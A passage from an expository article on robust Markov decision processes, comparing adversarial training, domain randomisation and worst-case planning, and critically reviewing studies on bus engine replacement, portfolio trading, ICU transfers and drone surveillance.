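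The goal is good average performance across environments, so despite the name, this is not robust planning in the sense used so far. In these tests the program also received each environment's true weights, so it faced no model ambiguity. The guarantee is weak. Suppose that γ = 0.9, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the library contains policies for exactly the right reward but for laws that differ from the true one by 0.01 in L1 distance. Even if the network makes no errors, the bound on the shortfall is then 20, which is the largest shortfall possible.

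### Adversarial training and domain randomisation

Engineers who train neural networks in simulators more often use two simpler techniques, neither of which requires an explicit ambiguity set.

In adversarial training, one program learns a policy while another, the adversary, learns to disturb the system, for example by pushing a simulated robot. The ambiguity set consists of the transition laws the permitted disturbances can produce. If the adversary observes the state and action and has a separate limit at each step, this set is (s,a)-rectangular, and training aims to solve the robust Bellman equation. A limit on the total disturbance across steps would make the set non-rectangular.

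In domain randomisation, the simulator draws physical parameters such as friction or mass at random for each run, and the program minimises the average cost across runs. This is the multi-model problem with a prior, so the objective includes no aversion to ambiguity. Redrawing the parameters in every period instead amounts to planning with the averaged law, which can understate the danger of a persistent fault. In the earlier example, the averaged law put the expected cost of the broken machine at 3.1 instead of 5.9. If the parameters stay fixed during a run, a policy with memory can also learn to recognise them.

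The two techniques can lead to different policies. In the three-state process, suppose that p is 0.4 or 0.8 with equal probability. Among policies without memory, domain randomisation favours always taking action 1, which costs 1.90 on average but 2.84 if p is 0.4. An opponent who must fix p before the learner acts would lead the learner towards the coin toss, which costs 2.37 for either value of p.

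| Method | Laws it prepares for | Objective | What remains with neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Q-learning and policy gradients | a chosen ball around the nominal law | worst case | no general guarantee |
| Adversarial training | whatever the opponent's disturbances can produce | worst case the opponent finds | a lower limit on the worst-case cost |
| Domain randomisation | the sampled range of parameters | average | a statistical estimate of the average cost |
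| Successor features | weighted sums of known features | average | a bound that includes the network's unknown error |

Most convergence proofs for robust learning assume a table with one entry per state-action pair. Mirza and colleagues also cover linear approximations, but only for a KL penalty. With neural networks, the learner may settle on a poor policy, and in adversarial training a weak opponent may miss the worst disturbance, which makes the policy look safer than it is. The highest cost the opponent causes is therefore only a lower bound on the worst-case cost.

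Average performance is easier to check after training. If a policy succeeds in 950 of 1,000 fresh simulations with random parameters, its average success rate is 95%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points, regardless of how the policy was trained. The estimate applies only to the distribution that the simulator samples from. A dangerous combination of parameters with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per simulation has only about a 10% chance of appearing in such a test.

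## What robust policies gain and cost in applications

Researchers have applied robust decision processes to many practical problems. Ho and colleagues list assortment planning, medical decisions, production, energy systems and efforts to delay nuclear weapons projects, among others. In all of them, a robust policy gives up some performance if the nominal model is right, in return for better performance if the true law is bad enough. Three quantities are easy to confuse when reading such studies:

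- The price of robustness is how much more the robust policy costs than the nominal policy when the nominal model is right.
- The gain is how much less the robust policy costs than the nominal policy under a bad law.
- The damage is how much a bad law raises the cost of the nominal policy.

The damage can be large while the gain is tiny, because a bad law usually makes every policy more expensive.

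### A small estimation error

*Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (Blesch and Eisenhauer, 2021) studies when to replace bus engines. It uses 4,292 monthly odometer readings from 37 buses, taken from John Rust's 1987 paper about Harold Zurcher, the maintenance manager of a bus fleet. Each month the manager pays either for basic maintenance, which costs 0.4 for every 5,000 miles on the engine, or for a new engine, which costs 50 and resets the mileage to zero. The manager also sees signs of wear that the records omit, so the model gives only a probability of replacement at each mileage.

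In the nominal model, a bus runs between 5,000 and 10,000 miles in about 60% of months, more than 10,000 in 1.2%, and less than 5,000 in the rest. The ambiguity set is a KL ball whose radius depends on a confidence level. With 95% confidence and 55 observations, the radius is 0.054, and under the worst-case distribution the share of months above 10,000 miles rises from 1.2% to 2.5%.

The robust policy replaces engines later. At 75,000 miles, the nominal policy keeps the old engine with probability 25%, compared with 33% for a robust policy with a 50% confidence level and 43% for one with a 95% level. Waiting longer can be the careful choice because, if buses run further each month, a new engine's maintenance costs stay low for less time, which makes paying 50 for one less attractive.

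A simplified calculation, which leaves out discounting and the signs of wear, shows roughly how much robustness changes the replacement mileage. If a bus runs u × 5,000 miles a month and gets a new engine every T months, the average monthly cost is 50/T + 0.2uT. This is lowest when the manager replaces the engine at √(250u) × 5,000 miles. That is about 62,000 miles under the nominal model, where u ≈ 0.62, and about 70,000 miles under the worst law in the 95% set, which increases use by about a quarter.

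| Policy | Monthly cost, use as estimated | Monthly cost, 25% more use |
|---|---|---|
| Replace at 62,000 miles | 5.00 | 5.62 |
| Replace at 70,000 miles | 5.03 | 5.59 |

The price and the gain are both below 1%. The damage is about 12%, close to the 14% that Blesch and Eisenhauer report for the nominal policy under the worst law in the 95% set. Their figure is the amount by which the policy's actual cost exceeds the cost the manager expected. By this calculation, a robust policy could have avoided very little of that excess.

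In the simulations, the robust policy with a 50% level beats the nominal policy, which trusts the estimate, only if the true law is at least as bad as the worst law in the 20% set. The robust policy with a 95% level beats the nominal policy only if the true law is at least as bad as the worst law in the 50% set. By a normal approximation, average use must then exceed its estimate by about 0.67 and 1.18 standard errors, respectively, which happens about 25% and 12% of the time.

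Two choices in the study make ambiguity look more important than it was for the real fleet. With Rust's own cost estimates, unrecorded signs of wear determined most decisions and ambiguity about mileage had little effect, so Blesch and Eisenhauer raised the maintenance and replacement costs. They also estimated one distribution of monthly use from all 4,292 readings, but chose the radius of the ambiguity set as if the manager had only 55, the average number per mileage level. With all the readings, the radius would be 78 times smaller, and the set would guard against an increase in use of about 3% instead of 25%.

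### A changed market

In their portfolio study, Neufeld and colleagues modeled an investor who chose each day how much to bet on a rise or fall in the shares of Apple, Microsoft, Google, eBay and Amazon, up to a fixed limit for each. They trained neural networks on prices from January 2010 to September 2018, then tested the resulting policies on real data from later periods with a falling, a volatile and a rising market. Only the rising market resembled the training data.

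The table shows total profits for policies that maximise expected profit alone. A radius of zero means no robustness.

| Ambiguity set | Radius | Falling, 68 days | Volatile, 99 days | Rising, 78 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 0 | −1.04 | −0.32 | 0.85 |
| Wasserstein | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.09 | −0.16 |
| Wasserstein | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.13 | 0.36 |
| Wasserstein | 0.1 | −0.15 | −0.11 | 0.09 |
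| Wasserstein | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Normal | 0 | −0.38 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Normal | 0.005 | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.18 |
| Normal | 0.025 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Normal | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| Normal | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

They also trained versions that subtract half the variance of the daily profit, which makes 16 robust policies in all. In the falling market, all 16 did better than the non-robust policy with the same nominal model and objective. In the volatile market 15 did better, and in the rising market 14 did worse.

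Much of the protection comes from trading less. With a Wasserstein radius of 0.3, daily profit swings in the falling market were about a fortieth as large as without robustness. Only four of the 16 robust policies made a profit in that market, so an investor who held no shares would have done better than the other 12.

The sizes of the effects are much less certain than their direction. The largest loss in the table, 1.04 over 68 days, is only about 1.4 standard errors from zero. With the variance penalty, the policy with a Wasserstein radius of 0.01 earned 1.47 in the rising market, while the non-robust policy earned 0.42. This contradicts Neufeld and colleagues' conclusion that the non-robust approach is the most profitable when the market resembles the training data. When the nominal model is good, a robust policy should not earn more than three times as much as the non-robust one, so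 luck or imperfect training probably contributed to the difference.

The study also can't show which shape of ambiguity set is better, because the two sets have different nominal models. The Wasserstein ball uses all the training returns, while the set of normal distributions uses only the last ten days. In the falling market, the non-robust policy based on the ten-day model lost 0.66 less than the one based on all the returns.

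Some of the caution may also come from sampling noise rather than from the ambiguity set. To find the worst case, the program draws ten laws from the set, estimates a policy's value under each from eight simulated outcomes, and takes the lowest estimate. Even if all ten laws were identical, the lowest estimate would on average lie about half a standard deviation of the simulated outcomes below the true value. Large bets have larger standard deviations, so this error lowers their estimated values more.

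### Which choice is the cautious one

*Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2020) examines when a hospital should move a patient from a general ward to intensive care before an emergency forces it to. The data cover 174,632 stays in 21 hospitals in Northern California. Every six hours, each patient on the ward receives one of ten severity scores. Without a transfer, the patient may move to another score, recover, die, or "crash" and need intensive care at once. In the data, 48% of patients who crash die.

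The nominal transition law has 130 probabilities, estimated from observed frequencies. Three ambiguity sets are built from 95% confidence intervals. One is (s,a)-rectangular. The other two are factor models with eight shared factors, which link errors at different scores, and one of these two sets is deliberately small.

In a model of a single patient, the nominal policy transfers everyone with a score of 6 or more, and the robust policy lowers that threshold to 5 for all three sets. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the robust threshold is never higher than the nominal one. This is because a transfer ends the process with a fixed reward, so a worse transition law lowers the value of waiting but not the value of a transfer.

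This shift by one score raises the share of patients transferred early from 10.2% to 27.1%, and intensive care has a limited number of beds. The single-patient model represents crowding only through a lower reward for transfers, so the researchers also simulate a whole hospital. If its managers want to keep average intensive care occupancy below 72%, they can start transfers at a score of 5 under the nominal law. Under the worst law in the small set, starting at 5 would raise occupancy to 74.0%, so they would have to start at 6, which gives 71.9%. Doubt about the same probabilities therefore leads to more transfers when the aim is to protect one patient, but fewer when the aim is to keep beds free.

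In simulation, the worst law in the small set raises mortality by 18% to 23%, and the worst laws in the other two sets raise it by 40% to 50%. These increases occur at every threshold, so they do not measure the gain from the robust one.

By contrast, when the researchers drew 20 laws at random from the confidence intervals, mortality differed from its nominal level by 3.8% on average and by 8.8% at most. They conclude that ordinary sensitivity analysis, which uses such random draws, can be too optimistic. But the comparison also suggests that the worst case is very unlikely, because random errors in 130 probabilities largely cancel out, while in the worst case they all push mortality in the same direction. In the larger factor set, the worst law for one threshold even puts 20 of the 130 probabilities outside their own confidence intervals.

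The simulation may also understate the worst case for the hospital, because Grand-Clément and colleagues choose the laws that minimize the single patient's reward. Other laws in the same sets could lead to higher mortality or more crowding.

The shape of the set also affects the advice. In general, more early transfers mean lower mortality and higher occupancy. Under the worst laws in the rectangular set, however, both mortality and occupancy fall as the hospital goes from no early transfers to transferring patients with scores of 8 and above. A manager who relied on this set would conclude that the first early transfers free up beds.

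### A set that shrinks with experience

None of these policies updates its ambiguity set as the true law becomes clearer. Choi and Li (2025) test one that does in *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions*. An uncrewed aircraft gathers information at 12 sites, each with one of three types of threat. It has four sensing modes, and the information it gets and the chance of detection both depend on the mode and the threat.

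They compare three planners:

- The nominal planner acts as if the most probable type at each site were the true one, and updates its beliefs after each observation.
- The fixed-set planner always prepares for the worst of the three types.
- The shrinking-set planner also prepares for the worst type, but drops a type from the set when its probability becomes low enough, and settles on one type when its probability becomes high enough.

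The table gives averages over 100 simulated missions of 2,000 steps each. The total also includes penalties for movement and detection and a bonus for visiting neglected sites.

| Planner | Information gathered | Detections | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 6,780 | 241 | −7,782 |
| Fixed set | 1,488 | 90 | 191 |
| Shrinking set | 5,882 | 39 | 9,861 |

The shrinking-set planner collects 13% less information than the nominal planner and is detected 84% less often. The fixed-set planner collects 78% less information than the nominal planner because it always uses the mode that is safest when the threat type is unknown. It is still detected more than twice as often as the shrinking-set planner. Each type of threat has a mode that is both safer and more informative against it, so a planner that identifies the type can collect more information with fewer detections.

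In a second test, with less regular sensor readings, the shrinking-set planner again gathered 13% less information than the nominal one, but avoided only 29% of the detections. The fixed-set planner had the lowest total reward of the three. Shrinking the set also reduces computation time. In the first test, a mission took 64 seconds to compute with the shrinking set, 94 with the fixed set and 43 with the nominal planner.

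The test favours the new method because the true threat is always one of the planner's three candidates, and the planner knows exactly how each candidate behaves. If the true threat were not among them, the planner could settle on a wrong candidate and stop being cautious. The threat also affects only rewards, not transitions, so the experiments do not test robustness to an unknown transition law.

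The comparison also lacks an ordinary Bayesian planner. Because detections carry a heavy penalty, such a planner might also choose the safe mode until it had identified the threat. The large advantage over the nominal planner may therefore come from taking uncertainty into account rather than from preparing for the worst.

### Are worst-case policies too conservative?

The criticism is mostly fair for large fixed sets. The aircraft that used a fixed set gathered little information, and the portfolios with the largest radii hardly traded. But a worst-case policy need not be expensive. In the simplified bus calculation, preparing for 25% more use than estimated costs less than 1% if the estimate is right.

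One reply to the charge is to use smaller sets. A 95% confidence level makes sense for a planner who wants a reliable upper bound on the cost, but it need not give the best performance. To find the level that does, Blesch and Eisenhauer simulated 100 datasets of 55 readings for each of many possible laws of bus use. They computed policies for confidence levels from 0 to 1 and averaged each policy's true performance over the datasets. The best level depends on how one then compares the laws:

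| Criterion | Best confidence level |
|---|---|
| Best average performance under the least favourable law | 0.36 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 0.1 |
| Best average over all laws, equally weighted | 0 |

Regret is the shortfall from what a manager who knew the law could achieve. Even under the most cautious criterion, the best level is far below 95%. Blesch and Eisenhauer explain why the largest possible set need not perform best. If the true law is the worst possible one, with every bus running as far as possible each month, the data will show this. A nominal policy fitted to those data does just as well as the robust one, and under other laws the nominal policy may do better. They report the comparisons as ranks and rescaled scores, so the differences in cost between these levels may be small.

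The results still depend on using rectangular sets, even though one unknown distribution governs use at every mileage. A set that kept the mileages linked would be less pessimistic at the same confidence level, so the best confidence level could be higher.

Learning also shrinks the ambiguity set. For their entropy-based sets, Ganguly and Křetínský prove that the price of robustness after t steps is at most a constant times log(t)/t, if one of the candidate models is true and the observations keep distinguishing between the candidates.

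Another response is to use a softer criterion. Of the three criteria for the bus problem, the two that do not focus on the least favourable law lead to less caution or none. In the portfolio study, the variance penalty is a softer form of caution than an ambiguity set, but its effect was inconsistent. Used without robustness, the penalty cut the loss in the falling market from 1.04 to 0.56 with the first nominal model but increased it from 0.38 to 0.57 with the second. It reduced profits in the rising market with both models.

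A planner can also choose the radius by its performance on data not used for training. Blesch and Eisenhauer describe a method by Gotoh, Kim and Lim that trades off the mean against the variance of this performance. Neufeld and colleagues recommend intermediate radii, 0.05 for the Wasserstein set and 0.025 for the normal one, because these did better than a non-robust policy in the first two test periods and still made a profit in the third. But they picked these radii after seeing the test results. An investor who had chosen the Wasserstein radius by profits in the falling market would have picked 0.01 and lost money in the other two periods.

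A radius chosen using extra data can protect only against the kinds of change those data contain. Data from the same environment show how much harm estimation errors do, and usually lead to a small radius. They contain little information about the radius needed if the market or the patients change later.

Many of the tests in the bus, hospital and surveillance studies expose planners only to laws that their own models anticipated. The hospital simulations and those based on Rust's bus data use laws from ambiguity sets or from the confidence intervals behind them, and the aircraft meets only threats on its list. These tests favor a robust policy, since it was designed for these laws or very similar ones. The search for the best confidence level is fairer, because Blesch and Eisenhauer fix the true law first and build each set from simulated readings, so the set can miss the true law. But the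 readings come from the same law that the policy later faces, so this test covers estimation error and not a later change in how the buses are used. The hospital data would allow a harder test, in which researchers estimate the model and choose the set using some of the 21 hospitals, then compare the policies under the transition frequencies of the others. Those frequencies would reflect real differences between hospitals and might lie outside the set.
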